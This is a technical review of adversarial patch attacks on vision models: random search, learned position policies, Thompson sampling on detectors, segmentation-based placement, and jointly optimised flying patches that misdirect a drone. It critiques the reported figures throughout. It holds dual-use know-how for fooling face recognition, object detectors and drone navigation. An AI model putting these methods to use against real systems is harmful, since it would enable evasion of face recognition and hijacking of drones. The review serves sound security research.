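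They argue that random search suits position particularly well because position is discrete. A gradient method needs a continuous set of options to move through, while random search needs only a way to propose valid options and a loss to compare them. A jump of 60 pixels is therefore no harder to evaluate than a jump of one. This argument seems right, but it shows only that random search can handle position, not that it finds better positions than other methods.

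### Random search against estimated gradients

To compare the two approaches, Croce and colleagues adapted the white-box attack of Rao and colleagues to work with estimated gradients. Each step used ten queries to estimate the gradient from five random directions and one more query to test shifting the patch by five pixels. They attacked 500 ImageNet photographs on VGG and ResNet. The untargeted attacks used patches of 20 by 20 pixels (0.8% of the image) and up to 10,000 queries per image. The targeted attacks used patches of 40 by 40 pixels (3.2%) and up to 50,000 queries.

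| Model and goal | Attack | Success (%) | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, untargeted | Estimated gradients | 55.1 | 5,879 | 7,230 |
| | Patch-RS | 87.8 | 2,160 | 429 |
| | True gradients | 98.3 | | |
| ResNet, untargeted | Estimated gradients | 40.6 | 6,870 | 10,000 |
| | Patch-RS | 79.5 | 2,808 | 438 |
| | True gradients | 82.2 | | |
| VGG, targeted | Estimated gradients | 23.9 | 44,134 | 50,000 |
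| | Patch-RS | 72.7 | 22,912 | 14,407 |
| | True gradients | 99.4 | | |
| ResNet, targeted | Estimated gradients | 18.4 | 45,370 | 50,000 |
| | Patch-RS | 55.6 | 30,290 | 34,775 |
| | True gradients | 94.8 | | |

The query figures include failed attacks, which use the whole budget. That is why a median can equal the limit.

Patch-RS clearly beats the attack with estimated gradients, but probably more because of the pattern than the position. At 11 queries per step, 10,000 queries allow 909 steps, nearly as many as the white-box attack's 1,000. The steps were much worse, though, because a patch of 20 by 20 pixels has 1,200 colour values and each gradient estimate used only five new directions plus the previous estimate. With true gradients, the attack beat Patch-RS in all four comparisons, even though it still moved the patch in small greedy shifts.

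An ablation also suggests that Patch-RS works better when it uses most of its queries to change the pattern rather than the position. On VGG, it succeeded on 87.8% of images with four pattern changes per shift of the patch, and on 76.8% with nine shifts per pattern change. The ablation did not test a fixed position, so the benefit of searching for one is unknown.

The same work provides better evidence for the argument about discreteness with an attack that changes 50 scattered pixels instead of a patch. The attacker has to choose 50 positions, and each pixel holds very little pattern. Random search raised VGG's robust test error to 98.2%, while a white-box version of PGD reached only 87.0%.

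### A learned policy for position

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, need far fewer queries because they use surrogate models, which the attacker can access fully. They attacked face recognition, where the model compares a photograph with a database of 5,752 people and returns the closest match. A dodging attack succeeds if the model fails to recognise the person, and an impersonation attack succeeds if it returns a particular other person.

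A neural network, the agent, looks at the photograph and produces one map per surrogate model, each the size of the photograph. From these maps come three choices:

- the patch's position, drawn at random with a probability for each pixel, and with zero probability wherever the patch would cover the eyes, nose or mouth;
- the weight of each surrogate model, drawn from a narrow bell curve;
- the step size for the pattern, drawn from 20 values between 0.01 and 0.2.

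The attacker optimises the pattern at the chosen position against the weighted surrogates, using 150 signed gradient steps with momentum (a method closely related to PGD), so the agent never chooses pixel values. The attacker then queries the target model once with the finished patch. The reward R is 1 minus the true identity's score in a dodging attack, and the target identity's score in an impersonation attack.

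After five such queries, the attacker updates the agent's weights θ along

(1/5) · sum over the five tries of [ R · ∇ log π(a) ]

where π(a) is the probability that the agent gave to the choices a it made, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Choices that earned a high reward become more likely. Position itself has no useful gradient, but the probability of choosing a given pixel changes smoothly with θ.

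The table shows success rates on three open-source models, with the average number of queries in brackets. Wei and colleagues attacked each target using three other models as surrogates. For comparison, they ran their own version of Rao and colleagues' attack with estimated gradients.

| Target | Dodging, learned policy | Dodging, estimated gradients | Impersonation, learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
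| FaceNet | 96.7% (11) | 76.8% (1,105) | 72.8% (27) |
| ArcFace50 | 72.1% (27) | 61.6% (1,475) | 49.5% (36) |
| CosFace50 | 62.5% (23) | 55.1% (2,117) | 40.1% (77) |

The low query counts depend heavily on the surrogate models. Eleven queries allow only two updates of the agent, so it can hardly have learned much about FaceNet by then. The attack also computes about 5,000 gradients on the surrogates over those 11 queries. Dodging success against CosFace50 varied widely with the choice of surrogates, from 11.5% with FaceNet alone to 33.5% with ArcFace50 and 62.5% with three models together. The comparison lacks an obvious control that draws positions at random, optimises the pattern on the surrogates in the same way and allows the same number of queries.

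Querying the target model can further improve a patch developed on surrogate models. When Wei and colleagues kept the patch's position fixed and refined its pattern with estimated gradients, the impersonation success rate on FaceNet rose from 72.8% to 87.4%, but the average number of queries rose from 27 to 1,311.

In the physical test, people were filmed wearing smoothed versions of the patterns printed on photo paper. When the wearer faced the camera, dodging worked in 100% of frames on FaceNet, 75.3% on ArcFace34 and 62.0% on CosFace50. The respective rates for impersonation were 83.3%, 65.1% and 46.7%. Turning the head by 45 degrees cut dodging on FaceNet to 36.4%, and a change of lighting cut impersonation to 41.4%.

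Subtracting these figures from the digital ones would not give the digital-to-physical gap, because the researchers printed only patches that had already succeeded digitally and counted video frames instead of photographs. They also give no result for a plain sticker of the same size, so net attack success is unknown.

### Patterns tied to their positions

Wei and colleagues justify searching for position and pattern together by claiming that a pattern optimised at one position works mainly near that position. If so, a method that alternates between the two can get stuck, because each improvement to the pattern makes the patch harder to move. They optimised patterns at fixed positions on faces, then tested each pattern at every other allowed position. The successful positions clustered around the original one. The patterns also tended to resemble nearby facial features, so a patch near an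 eye came to look like an eye.

In their test of small shifts, moving a finished 25×30-pixel patch by two pixels hardly affected dodging. Moving it by five pixels reduced success from 96.7% to 79.2% on FaceNet and from 72.1% to 53.1% on ArcFace50, though most of the successful attacks still worked.

*TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger support, from tests on a robot controller. A patch placed in one corner of the image stopped every task, but the same patch had almost no effect in the other corners. Patches re-optimised for those corners stopped every task again.

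But the claim holds only for patterns that the attacker optimised at one position. Croce and colleagues trained universal patches at random positions on 30 images, drawing new images and positions every 10,000 iterations. The finished patches, 50 by 50 pixels, produced the target label on VGG in 70.8% of tests at random positions on new images. Yakura and colleagues likewise compared two of their own methods and found that patterns optimised to tolerate movement worked in various locations, while patterns optimised together with a position worked only close to it. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) also found that placing a patch in the same type of location as in training mattered more than placing it over the most salient part of the image, which gave no statistically significant gain.

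So a pattern's dependence on its position comes from how the attacker made the pattern. This may also explain why shrinking the shifts over the course of the search works well in Patch-RS. Early on, the pattern is still mostly random, so moving it does little harm. Later, the search has fitted it to its surroundings, and a long jump would nearly always raise the margin.

### Counting queries and area on detectors

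A larger patch usually needs fewer queries, so a query count is hard to interpret without the patch's area. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports both query count and patch area. Its attack, PatchBandit, starts with a small patch and enlarges it only when progress stalls.

PatchBandit divides the image into a grid of possible positions and describes each by four features, including its overlap with the nearest object and how textured the area is. A linear model uses these features to predict how much a patch there would lower the detector's confidence. At each iteration, the attacker draws one set of weights that is plausible given the results so far, and picks the position where those weights predict the largest drop. This technique, Thompson sampling, tries uncertain positions often at first and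 settles on good ones as evidence builds up. The attacker then queries the detector with several noisy versions of the pattern at that position and moves the pattern towards the versions that did best.

The attack counts as a success only if the detector's confidence in its original top class drops by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or less. The next table compares the growing patch with one fixed at 160 by 160 pixels, on two conventional detectors (YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN) and one transformer-based detector (YOLOS).

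| Detector | Patch | Success (%) | Median area (% of image) | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Growing | 77.5 | 8.3 | 1,079 |
| | Fixed | 71.1 | 14.8 | 133 |
| Faster R-CNN | Growing | 89.7 | 0.9 | 177 |
| | Fixed | 79.6 | 14.8 | 111 |
| YOLOS | Growing | 59.1 | 8.3 | 290 |
| | Fixed | 55.4 | 14.8 | 35 |

On YOLOv5, the growing patch needed about eight times as many queries as the fixed patch but covered little more than half the area. Comparing only query counts would make the fixed patch look like the better attack.

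The query counts are unreliable. A second table in the same paper gives a median of 49 queries for the growing patch on YOLOv5 and 8 on Faster R-CNN. Both are about 22 times lower than the figures above, so one table may count iterations and the other individual calls to the detector. For YOLOS the two tables agree, so it is unclear what its figure of 290 measures. The paper uses the 49 to claim that PatchBandit needs over three orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier attack with a budget of 110,000. Using the first table's 1,079 for YOLOv5, the difference would be about a hundredfold.

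The evidence that placement features help is also mixed. A version of the attack without them succeeded slightly more often on YOLOv5 (78.9%) and YOLOS (61.3%) and about as often on Faster R-CNN (89.6%), though it needed twice as many queries on Faster R-CNN. The features also rely on the true boxes around the objects. An attacker who sees only the detector's outputs would have to use its predicted boxes instead.

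### Scoring the plain image separately

MohajerAnsari and colleagues can add EOT to the objective, but they always judge success on the plain patched image, without any rotation, rescaling or change of light, because an average over transformed views can hide a failure. Suppose a detector's confidence that an unpatched image shows a bicycle is 0.90. With the patch, its confidence falls to 0.05 in each of nine transformed views and 0.50 in the plain one. The average of 0.095 would pass the test, but the detector would still have a fair chance of reporting the bicycle in the plain image, which is the one the attacker wanted to spoil.

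The plain success rate does not measure robustness to changes of view, and the paper tabulates only the plain rate. With EOT in the objective, plain success on YOLOv5 was 79.3%, close to the 77.5% without it, but the attack used 1,582 queries instead of 1,079. It is unknown whether the extra queries made the patches work in more views.

The physical test used one printed patch, photographed on bottles in four conditions. In two of them, YOLOv5's top prediction was a chair or a television. In the other two, which used new bottles, it still detected a bottle, with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but misplaced the box. MohajerAnsari and colleagues count these two results as errors too, although neither would meet the 0.10 limit they set for digital attacks.

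### Attacks with different access

The next table sets out what each attack needs, and how its query figures came about.

| Attack | What it reads from the target | What else it needs | Query figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with estimated gradients, as run by Croce and colleagues | Scores | Nothing | Mean and median over all images |
| Patch-RS | Scores | Nothing | Mean and median over all images |
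| Learned policy of Wei and colleagues | Scores | Full access to similar models | Mean over successful attacks |
| PatchBandit | Confidence for each class | Boxes around the objects | Median, with two conflicting sets |

The learned policy's average of 11 queries can't be compared directly with Patch-RS's 2,160, because the two attacks faced different tasks and only the learned policy had surrogate models. The Patch-RS average also includes failed attacks. Without them, its figure on VGG would fall to roughly 1,070.

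Figures from different papers can disagree even on the same model. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) compares its attack with Patch-RS partly using figures from *IMPACT* (Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), an attack that searches over the shape, location, number and content of several patches. For Patch-RS on the transformer ViT-B/16, with patches covering 2% of the image, the figures from *IMPACT* are 91.8% success and 1,524 queries on average. When Gupta and colleagues ran Patch-RS themselves, they got 94.3% and 2,915 queries. A ranking by queries that mixes the two sources could easily be wrong.

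The matched comparison on ResNet-50 is more trustworthy because all three attacks used the same images, hardware and way of counting. STROKE, which scatters thin, plainly coloured rectangles over the image, succeeded on 98.4% of images with 796 queries on average. IMPACT reached 95.8% with 839 queries, and Patch-RS 92.4% with 1,557. The attacks did not cover quite equal areas, however, because STROKE stops adding rectangles when the average coverage across all images reaches 2%, so individual images can exceed 2%.

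The order changed again in a small test with a phone camera held 20 centimetres from the pictures. STROKE's success rate fell from 99% digitally to 46%, and IMPACT's fell from 85% to 52%. Neither attack had optimised its patches for printing or viewing.

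## Testing every position in an image

If the pattern never changes, a computer can test a patch at every position in an image. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) came close to this with PatchMap, a dataset of the classifier ResNet-50's predictions with a ready-made patch at thousands of positions in each image. Because the pattern stays the same, the data show how much position alone matters.

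Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) made the patterns for an earlier paper, *ImageNet-Patch*. They optimised ten patches, each for its own target class, against three networks at once, none of which was ResNet-50. During optimisation they rotated each patch at random by up to 22.5 degrees and shifted it by up to 68 pixels from the centre of the image, so the finished patterns tolerate movement.

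The preprint describes a sweep of all ten patches at three sizes (50, 25 and 10 pixels wide) over ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Each patch moves in steps of two pixels, giving 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions. The researchers released data for only two patches, "Plate" and "Guitar", on 2,000 images. They picked these two after a trial on 50 images, in which Guitar could fool the model from at least one position in 94% of images and Plate in 84%. The other eight patches could do so in 76% to 83%.

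The journal version of *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, published in December 2025, reports a trial in which steps of one pixel gave the same results as steps of two. It attributes this to ResNet-50's first layer, which moves its filters across the image two pixels at a time. This explanation is doubtful, because shifting the patch by one pixel, unlike shifting it by two, changes how it lines up with those filters. The trial result is a better reason to use two-pixel steps.

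### Typical positions and the best position

For each image that the model classifies correctly without a patch, let q be the share of positions where the patch causes an error. The success rate at a random position is the average of q over these images. The success rate at the best position is the share of these images with q above zero, since the attack needs only one position that causes an error.

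Suppose a patch is tested at 100 positions in each of four images and causes an error at 90, 50, 2 and 0 of them. A patch placed at random succeeds in 142 of 400 cases, or 35.5%. A patch placed at the best position in each image succeeds on three of the four images, or 75%. The third image, where only two positions work, adds 0.5 percentage points to the random-position rate and 25 to the best-position rate.

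The next table gives both measures for ResNet-50, in per cent. Kimhi and colleagues do not give a random-position figure for the smallest patches.

| Patch | Width in pixels | Random position | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 50 | 39 | 84 |
| Plate | 25 | 19 | 79 |
| Plate | 10 | | 69 |
| Guitar | 50 | 32 | 94 |
| Guitar | 25 | 19 | 82 |
| Guitar | 10 | | 71 |

Position matters more for small patches. Halving the width of the Plate patch halved its success at random positions but reduced it by only five points at the best position. Among the large patches, Plate did better than Guitar at random positions but worse at the best ones. Testing only one random position per image would therefore lead an evaluator to misjudge which patch is the greater threat when the attacker can search for the best position.

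The best-position figures favor the attacker, who gets thousands of tries per image and needs only one success. To find the best position, the attacker would have to query the model at every point on the grid or have a copy of the model. The attacker also could not keep a printed patch within two pixels of a chosen spot while the camera moves.

A map made with a fixed pattern shows where that pattern works, which may differ from where the model is vulnerable. Lu and colleagues optimised a patch for one corner of a robot's view, and it hardly worked in the other three. A map made with that patch would have shown one vulnerable corner instead of four.

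*InfraPatch* deals with this by briefly optimising a pattern at each position before comparing positions. The attacker draws five random positions, optimises a fresh pattern at each for ten steps, and continues from the most promising one for up to 290 more. The search ends early if a pattern succeeds during one of the short runs. This method tests very few positions, but it ranks them by how well an optimised patch could perform at each.

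### Placing the patch over the object

Kimhi and colleagues also propose a way to choose a position without querying the target model. A segmentation model, which labels each pixel as background or a type of object, produces an object-confidence map. Each value in the map is 1 minus the probability that the pixel is background. The attacker slides the patch's mask over the map, adds up the values it covers at each position, and picks the position with the highest total.

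Here is an invented map for an image of 4 by 4 pixels:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Row 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Row 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Row 4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A 2 by 2 patch fits in nine places. In the top left corner it covers 0.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.8. In the middle it covers 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 3.0, the highest total, so the patch goes there.

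The researchers compared this heuristic with random placement and with a "fixed" rule that uses the best of four preset offsets from the image centre. The table shows the preprint's attack success rates, in per cent, for the 50-pixel Plate patch. The last model in the table was trained to resist faint changes to whole images.

| Model | Random | Fixed | Segmentation | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
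| ResNet-50 | 39 | 32 | 46 | 7 |
| ResNet-18 | 57 | 46 | 63 | 6 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48 | 41 | 55 | 7 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 37 | 35 | 43 | 6 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 36 | 31 | 39 | 3 |

The heuristic beats random placement every time, but not by much. On ResNet-50 it gains 7 of the 45 points between random placement and the best position. With the Guitar patch it gains 4 of 62 points. Its larger gains over the fixed rule mean little, because that rule does worse than random placement on all five models.

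The gains are modest partly because the map shows where the object is but not which part of it matters. If a dog fills half the picture, a patch anywhere inside its outline gets nearly the same total, although covering the head should do more harm than covering the flank. The segmentation model was also trained on PASCAL VOC, which labels only 20 types of object, whereas ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

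A reviewer of the journal version asked for stronger baselines, including placement guided by Grad-CAM, a method that uses a classifier's gradients to map which regions support its prediction. Kimhi and colleagues replied that their heuristic needs no optimisation and should not be compared with methods that do, and that Grad-CAM requires the target's weights. These are good reasons to report such methods separately, but a reader still cannot tell how much lower the attack's success rate is without the weights. By their estimate, the two methods add similar amounts to the running time, about 40% for segmentation and 50% to 60% for Grad-CAM.

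### Errors in the reported figures

Several of the paper's headline numbers are wrong or inconsistent, and the journal version corrects only some of them.

Both versions say that a 10 by 10 patch covers about 2% of the image, but it covers 100 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or 0.2%. A patch covering 2% would be about 32 pixels wide. The correction makes the result more striking, since a patch a tenth of the stated size could still cause an error at some position in about 70% of images.

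Both the preprint and the journal version report an average gain of 8 points for the heuristic over random placement on the four standard models, but the average in the preprint's table is 6.5. The journal version changed the EfficientNet-B1 figures, which lowers the average to 6.0. It also added average gains for each patch and size, which range from 2.4 to 5.8 points. The claimed 13-point gain over the fixed rule, however, matches the preprint's table.

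**Number of tests.** The preprint's design implies 50,000 images × 10 patches × 3 sizes × 12,544 positions, or about 19 billion placements, but its text reports 110 million forward passes and its abstract over 150 million. The preprint attributes the reduction to batching and to discarding placements that extend outside the frame, but discarding those would remove only about a fifth. A new table in the journal version explains most of the discrepancy, since 2,000 images × 2 patches × 3 sizes × 12,544 positions is 150,528,000 placements. About 118 million of these fit entirely inside the frame, which is close to the 110 million passes. The journal version's design section still describes the larger sweep.

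**Loss of confidence.** The journal version has a new inconsistency between two tables. One gives the average fall in ResNet-50's confidence in the correct label as 0.62 when the large Plate patch is at the worst position in each image. The other gives 0.63 for random positions and 0.69 for the segmentation heuristic. No position can lower confidence more than the worst one, so either a table is wrong or the two cover different images.

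### Covering the object or exploiting the pattern

Neither version reports a test with a plain patch of the same size, so the net attack success at each position is unknown. This matters particularly for the segmentation heuristic, because it picks the position where any opaque square would hide the largest part of the object. Kimhi and colleagues justify the heuristic by arguing that hiding the pixels most important for recognition should hurt the classifier.

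Covering part of an image can cause errors even when the patch has no pattern. *PatchAttack* (2020) includes an attack that uses only grey rectangles. A neural network learns to choose the corners of each rectangle, and its reward rises as the true label becomes less likely and falls as the covered area grows.

Pintor and colleagues' results also suggest that the intended pattern is not the whole explanation. Their patches lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50, adversarially trained with the same method as the one in PatchMap, from 53.5% to 38.5%, but the model predicted the patch's target class in only 0.3% of cases. PatchMap would include all of these errors because it counts any wrong label as a success. The pattern does have some effect, since optimised patches did more damage than random ones across the 127 models they tested. But their comparison does not show how that difference varies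 with position.

Moving a grey square over the same grid would settle the question. *InfraQR* (2026), an attack on models that interpret infrared images, uses a plain grey square to choose where to place its patch. The attacker tries the square at positions along the border of the image, keeps the position where it does the most harm, and then optimises a pattern there. The paper compares several patch designs at the same position, so differences between them come from the patterns and how the researchers optimised them.

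### Learning a distribution of positions

In *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, Wei and colleagues (2023) also kept the pattern fixed, usually as an ordinary cartoon sticker. They first tried the sticker at every point on a grid on each of 100 photographs of faces and mapped where it made face classifiers fail. The harmful positions formed clusters, and the clusters for different models partly overlapped. Positions learned on one model should therefore help an attacker find harmful positions for another.

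The attack has three steps:

1. Train a neural network that takes a photograph and returns five bell curves over the sticker's horizontal position, vertical position and rotation. Five curves allow for several separate clusters.
2. Draw positions from the curves, paste the sticker there, and measure the loss on a surrogate model. Update the network to maximise E[L] + λH, where L is the loss, H is the entropy (a measure of how spread out the positions are) and λ sets its weight. Without H, the curves could shrink to a single point.
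3. Query the target model. One version searches for a single good position near the centre of the curves. Another uses estimated gradients to adjust the curves themselves.

The second step uses gradients with respect to position, which Yakura and colleagues had rejected as nearly zero. Wei and colleagues avoid this problem by using interpolation to place the sticker between pixels. If the sticker moves 0.3 pixels to the right, each pixel's new value mixes 70% of its old value with 30% of its neighbour's. Small movements then change the image slightly, and averaging over many sampled positions gives the network information about a wider area than a single gradient could.

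The next table shows success rates, in per cent, on 1,000 face photographs, with the model FaceNet as the surrogate.

| Target | Earlier black-box search | Learned centre, no queries | Random draws | Search for one position | Adjusted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 31.3 | 23.1 | 36.6 | 44.5 | 61.9 |
| MobileFaceNet | 65.9 | 52.4 | 83.4 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| ArcFace | 43.7 | 12.7 | 28.1 | 36.7 | 53.2 |
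| CosFace | 61.6 | 17.5 | 35.7 | 47.4 | 65.5 |

The learned distribution transfers better to some models than to others. On ArcFace and CosFace, both random draws and the search for one position did worse than the earlier search. Only adjusting the distribution to the target beat the earlier search on all four models.

The search for one position was limited to 500 queries per image, yet its reported average on ArcFace is 895. That figure is consistent with dividing the total queries by the number of successful attacks. If the 63.3% of attacks that failed each used all 500 queries, they would account for 0.633 × 500 / 0.367 = 862 of the 895.

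On ImageNet, adjusting the distribution lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 68.8% to 27.5%. Transformer models lost less accuracy, with ViT-B/16 falling from 78.2% to 61.4%. On faces, stickers also worked better than random noise or a pattern from an earlier adversarial patch attack. So a searched position can greatly reduce accuracy even with a pattern that nobody has optimised, which makes the missing control in PatchMap more important.

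Wei and colleagues also pasted a real sticker on a volunteer's face. The attack succeeded in 85.4% of images taken from the front and 56.5% with the head turned 30 degrees. They tested only one volunteer, so these results are weak evidence of how well the attack works on other faces.

The learned positions also helped with defence. Against the adjusted distribution, a normally trained FaceNet model failed in 83.0% of cases. Training with stickers in random positions reduced the failure rate to 31.4%, and training with positions drawn from the learned distribution reduced it to 6.0%.

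### Choosing a position where changes are hard to see

An attacker may also want a position where people are unlikely to notice the patch. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) chooses the position first and then alters the pixels there as inconspicuously as possible. Its patches are meant to be nearly invisible, so they are an exception to the usual definition.

The position search combines two maps. A Grad-CAM map J shows which pixels support the correct label. A second map, σ, measures how much neighbouring pixels vary, because people notice changes less in busy textures than on smooth surfaces. The score of a position is

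sum over the pixels in the patch of J · (σ + λ)

where λ is a small constant. Suppose one region has J = 0.9 and σ = 0.1, and another has J = 0.6 and σ = 0.5. Ignoring λ, they score 0.09 and 0.30 per pixel, so the attacker picks the second region although the model relies on it less. To calculate σ, Dutta and Zhang use the smaller of the horizontal and vertical variation. This avoids straight edges, which vary strongly in one direction only and where changes are easy to see.

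The patch starts as an exact copy of the pixels underneath. Each gradient step makes the target label more likely and the true label less likely, with a penalty for visible changes. The step multiplies a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same factor, so the pixel becomes lighter or darker but keeps its hue. As in PGD, the attacker then clips the values to between 0 and 1. The attack stops when the model gives the target label a probability of 0.9, or after 1,000 steps.

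With patches covering 14% of the image, the attack made four ImageNet classifiers classify 99.1% to 99.6% of images as "toaster". In a study, 28 participants picked out the altered image in 4.2% of comparisons, versus 94.5% when the alterations came from a version of PGD that limited each pixel's change to 16/255. Smaller patches were less effective. On one transformer model, Dutta and Zhang report a success rate of 72.2% with patches covering 2% of the image and 99.4% with patches covering 14%.

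The choice of position probably contributes little to the high success rates. Two older attacks that used conspicuous patches of the same size without this position search reached 93.6% to 100% on the same models. When an attacker can optimise the pattern freely over such a large area, many positions work, and choosing one carefully mainly makes the patch harder to see. The search is also slow. An attack on Swin Transformer Base took about 19 seconds per image, and most of the overhead came from choosing the position.

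For a physical test, Dutta and Zhang started each patch from a picture of a sticker instead of the image underneath, and trained it to work at four positions proposed by different models. They photographed objects from five classes, taking five photographs of each object, and the printed patches caused errors in 70% of the photographs.

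## Optimising position and pattern together for patches carried by drones

A printed patch usually stays where the attacker put it, but a small drone can carry one to almost any position in another drone's view and keep moving it. In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) used flying patches to draw a drone away from the person it was following. They optimised position and pattern together by gradient descent and then tested printed patches in flight.

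The victim drone ran PULP-Frontnet, a neural network that Palossi, Zimmerman and colleagues (2021) designed for a 27-gram quadcopter and described in *Fully Onboard AI-powered Human-Drone Pose Estimation*. The network takes a greyscale image of 160 by 96 pixels and estimates how far ahead a person is, how far to the side, how high, and which way they are facing. The drone then flies to a spot in front of the person, 1.3 metres away in Palossi and colleagues' tests.

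Because these outputs are measurements rather than classes, the attacker in a targeted attack chooses a false position for the person. The loss is the distance in metres between that position and the network's estimate. If the attacker wants the person to appear 1 metre to the right and the network estimates 0.2 metres to the right, with distance and height as intended, the loss is 0.8 metres.

### How position gets a gradient

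Hanfeld and colleagues describe the placement of a patch with an affine matrix, which scales and shifts it:

T = [ s, 0, t_x ; 0, s, t_y ; 0, 0, 1 ]

The semicolons separate the rows. Multiplying T by a point (u, v, 1) on the patch gives its position in the image, (s·u + t_x, s·v + t_y). For example, if horizontal coordinates run from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right edge on both the patch and the image, then s = 0.3 and t_x = 0.5 put the patch's left edge at 0.2 and its right edge at 0.8. For a flying patch, the scale corresponds to the distance between the drones and the shift to the direction. The general matrix also includes a rotation, but the researchers set it to zero because an ordinary quadcopter cannot hover at a tilt.

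To draw the patch, the computer runs this mapping backwards. For each image pixel it works out which point of the patch belongs there, and that point usually falls between patch pixels. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, showed that mixing the nearest pixels gives gradients for the placement as well as for the pixel values. Take two neighbouring patch pixels, A = 0.2 and B = 0.8, and a point that lies a fraction f of the way from A to B. The image pixel gets the value

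V = (1 − f)·A + f·B

which is 0.38 when f = 0.3. Raising A by 0.1 raises V by 0.07, so the gradient for that pattern pixel is 0.7. Moving the point a tenth of a pixel towards B raises V to 0.44, so the gradient for position is B − A = 0.6. The chain rule combines these slopes over the whole patch and converts them into gradients for s, t_x and t_y. One backward pass therefore covers both pattern and position.

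Interpolation removes the zero gradient that deterred Yakura and colleagues, but the gradient is still local. In two dimensions, each interpolated value depends on only the four nearest pixels, which *Linearized Multi-Sampling for Differentiable Image Transformation* (2019) describes as a major drawback. The gradient shows whether to move the patch slightly left or right, but not whether the other side of the image would be better.

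Earlier work had used parts of this method. Thys and colleagues placed their patches with similar matrices but drew their values at random to make the pattern robust. *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (2021) made the shift differentiable and used gradients to train a network that produces patches and their locations. Wei and colleagues added rotation for stickers with a fixed pattern.

### Joint, split and hybrid updates

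*Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues, 2023) had introduced the drone attack a few months earlier, with a single patch and only in simulation. It compared three schemes, which the later paper extends to several patches. All three use Adam and search for one patch position per target, so that the attacker can change the victim's estimate by moving the patch.

- Joint: every step updates the pattern and the positions at once.
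- Split: each round updates the pattern while the positions stay fixed, then searches for better positions while the pattern stays fixed. For each target, the search tries the current position and 19 random ones, adjusts each with gradients for one pass through the training images, and keeps the one with the lowest loss.
- Hybrid: joint updates come first, followed by the same position search with a fixed pattern.

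A loss with two valleys shows why the random positions can help. Let t be the patch's horizontal position, from −1 to 1, and let the loss be the smaller of 0.30 + (t + 0.5)² and 0.05 + (t − 0.5)². The loss has a shallow valley at t = −0.5, where it is 0.30, and a deep one at t = 0.5, where it is 0.05, with a ridge between them at t = −0.125. With a step size of 0.25, each gradient step halves the patch's distance to the bottom of the valley it is in.

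| Starting position | Loss at the start | After one step | After two steps | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = −0.8 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| t = 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The patch that starts at −0.8 never reaches the deep valley, because it would have to climb the ridge first. But any position between 0 and 1 has a loss below 0.30 before the first step, and a random draw has a 50% chance of landing there. The chance that 19 draws all miss that range is about one in 500,000.

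In the real attack, the positions with low loss shift because the pattern changes too. In the earlier paper, Hanfeld and colleagues observed that the random positions beat the current one only during the first few rounds. This is probably because the pattern gradually adapts to its position, as Wei and colleagues found with patches on faces. Later restarts therefore take as much computation as early ones but achieve little.

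### Assigning patches to targets

An attacking drone can carry up to four patches on the sides of a box and turn to show one of them. Each patch can then specialise in some of the targets, but the attacker doesn't know in advance which patch suits which target. Hanfeld and colleagues therefore start with a soft assignment. For a given target, patch m gets the weight

e^(−L_m) / (sum of e^(−L) over all patches)

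where L_m is its loss, and the optimisation minimises the weighted average of the losses. If two patches have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 and the average is 0.47. Lowering the first patch's loss by 0.01 lowers the average by about 0.009, while the same improvement in the second lowers it by only 0.0007. The better patch thus gets nearly all of the training for that target, while the other can improve on a different one.

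This preference is much weaker when both patches work well. Losses of 0.05 and 0.15 give weights of 0.52 and 0.48, even though the second loss is three times the first. For its final choice, the joint scheme picks the patch with the lowest loss for each target. The split and hybrid schemes draw the assignment at random using the weights, so in this example they would pick the worse patch almost half the time.

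In simulations with up to ten targets, three patches gave a much lower loss per target than one, but five were only slightly better than three. The loss was higher when the target was a false position far above or below the camera. Such positions were rare in PULP-Frontnet's training data.

### Simulation results

The main comparison used two patches and two targets, both one metre ahead, with one a metre to the left and the other a metre to the right. The researchers had 6,144 images without patches, including 2,116 from their own laboratory, and kept 10% for testing. During optimisation they added noise to the positions and images and distorted the perspective, similar to EOT. They also kept the scale between 0.2 and 0.4, which limits placement much as clipping limits pixel values. They ran each scheme ten times.

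On the test images, the hybrid scheme's average loss was 14% lower than the joint scheme's and 0.5% lower than the split scheme's. The split and hybrid schemes took about ten times as long as the joint one, so Hanfeld and colleagues prefer joint optimisation despite its higher loss. In the earlier single-patch experiment, the hybrid scheme was 42% better than the joint scheme and 4% better than the split scheme, but it needed about thirty times the joint scheme's computing time.

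The joint scheme also looks like the better choice because, in the time one hybrid run takes, an attacker could run joint optimisation ten times from different starting positions and keep the best result. The comparison uses the average of the joint runs rather than the best of ten. The split and hybrid schemes also used the test images to assign patches to targets, which may have made their test losses slightly too low.

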